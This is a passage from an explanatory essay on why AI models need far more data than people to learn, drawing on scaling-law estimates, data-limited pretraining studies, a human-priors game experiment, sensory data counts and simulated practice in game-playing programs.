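With DeepMind's values, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, unlimited model size cuts the data needed by a factor of 8.5. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, 0.348 and 0.366, the factor is 7.1. Patel rounds it to about ten. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, with size and data in the best proportion, would therefore still need more than a trillion tokens if its size were unlimited, which is thousands of times as many as a person takes in.

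This result applies only to models trained in the best proportion, about 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train small models for much longer because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion weights would train on 16 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, a model of unlimited size could reach the same loss with about 90 billion tokens, about 175 times fewer. Size therefore explains more of the gap for small models than Patel's figure suggests, but it still does not explain a factor of 50,000.

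The Chinchilla formula is also less reliable when data is scarce. It has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that a bigger model helps equally with any amount of data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with 100 to 400 million tokens and found that having less data hurt larger models more. Making a model bigger may therefore make up for missing data even less than the formula predicts.

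### Training with little data

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly, because they could easily get more text. Researchers have now started to measure how much models can learn when text is limited but computing power is not.

Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel estimates for a childhood. With the usual settings, too many passes through the text or too many weights made the results worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely. They prevented this with up to 30 times the usual *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating, they estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match an unlimited number of these models, each of unlimited size. When they continued training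 existing models on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with 73 billion.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes falls quickly. Stronger weight decay and averaging continue to help well beyond that point. Xu and colleagues got a further gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data, by also training models on copies of the text with random words hidden.

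The Slowrun benchmark gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens and does not limit computation. *q0* (2026) reports that its starting method matched reference models trained on a billion tokens, and that its new techniques improved on that result.

These savings start from different baselines, so multiplying them would be misleading. They are also small compared with a factor of 50,000. But they came from fairly simple changes, so current training methods are probably not near any limit on learning from text.

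### What people already know

A common reply to comparisons like Patel's is that people never start from nothing. A teenager in a driving lesson already knows about objects, distances and other people's intentions, while a new network starts with random weights. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps.

Researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't explain the goal. They then changed how the game looked but kept its structure, and paid 120 people to play each version.

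| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Ladders and platforms hard to recognise, and no two alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All these cues masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

With all the cues masked, players explored almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to more than double the pay. Some who finished said they had to memorise the game.

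A learning program played simpler versions of the game because the full game was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, made no significant difference to the program, because it had no such knowledge to begin with. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the design of its network, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen.

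The experiment shows that what people already know about objects can speed up learning about tenfold, but not that this explains the whole gap. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Even with unfamiliar graphics, people were about 600 times more efficient. Some of that advantage must come from knowledge that still applied, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves the player left, but nobody has measured how much.

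### Senses and genes

Some of what people know comes from experience other than words. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits this way. A language model trained on 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, has received 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received more data than the model.

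Gwern finds such counts unconvincing because most of what people see is predictable. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives billions of bits but learns little from most of them. People who are born blind or deaf miss much of this data, yet Patel notes that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but not that people could do without sensory experience altogether, since blind people still hear and touch things.

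Evolution might also have done much of the learning in advance. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to contain the weights of a trained network. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the largest models fill terabytes.

It could still contain a good way of learning. Only a few lines of code made the network in Dubey and colleagues' program treat a pattern the same way anywhere on the screen, which saved it a lot of practice. Patel suggests that evolution similarly gave the brain good settings and goals for learning, and that people acquire the rest during their lives. If so, engineers may be able to find equally short descriptions of a good way to learn.

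Trained language models have a head start too. A model that has never seen a programming tool can often use it correctly after reading the manual once, which looks much more like human learning. Forethought calls this kind of learning far more efficient than training from scratch, though it still has large weaknesses. It also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has to read the manual again in the next conversation.

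The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks machines still lag behind people even when they get comparable experience. He argues that if current methods were as good as the brain's, engineers could let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then give it 30 hours of driving lessons. In his view, this would be much easier than what self-driving companies do now, so they would have done it already if it worked.

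One possible answer is that the resulting network would be too big for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights of 4 bits each. That is about one weight for every 3,000 synapses in the brain, using Patel's estimate of the number of synapses. The comparison is rough because a synapse may not be equivalent to a weight. Byrnes doesn't think size is the obstacle, and nobody has tried the experiment at full scale.

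### Practice in the head

People also learn by imagining what would happen if they acted differently, and some programs do something similar. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan moves and reuse old experience. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it scored higher than the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did very badly on some others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and it scored about 100 points against a human score of about 70,000.

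Programs like this need little contact with the real game, but Byrnes argues that their simulated practice still matters. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million internally, those 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns, and people can't practise on that scale.

Whether to count a program's imagined games when comparing it with people depends on the purpose of the comparison. When real trials are scarce, as with crash tests or harvests, a program that can replace most of them with imagined ones has a great advantage. But a comparison meant to test whether the brain has a better method of learning should include the imagined games, because they show how much computation the program needs to reach the same skill.

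### People may not be near the limit either

Forethought treats people as proof that learning with much less data is possible, and expects machines eventually to do as well or better. Human learning also has room for improvement. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need exponentially fewer. But Gwern observes that children often watch the same video hundreds of times, and explore a new game largely at random, whereas an adult would learn faster by being more systematic.

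Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

People forget a lot too. Gwern notes that a language model can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do without special techniques. This doesn't make the model a better learner overall, and Gwern speculates that remembering less may help people generalise. But the comparison shows that the human brain doesn't keep all the information it receives, so a different learner could get more from the same experience.

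Machines can also share what they learn. If a machine needs 1,000 times as many hours of practice as a person, 10,000 copies that practise at once and pool their results could still learn the skill in a tenth of the time the person takes. This works for driving, where each copy can get results within seconds. If the skill is growing wheat, 10,000 copies could run 10,000 fields, but they would all have to wait until harvest to see the results.
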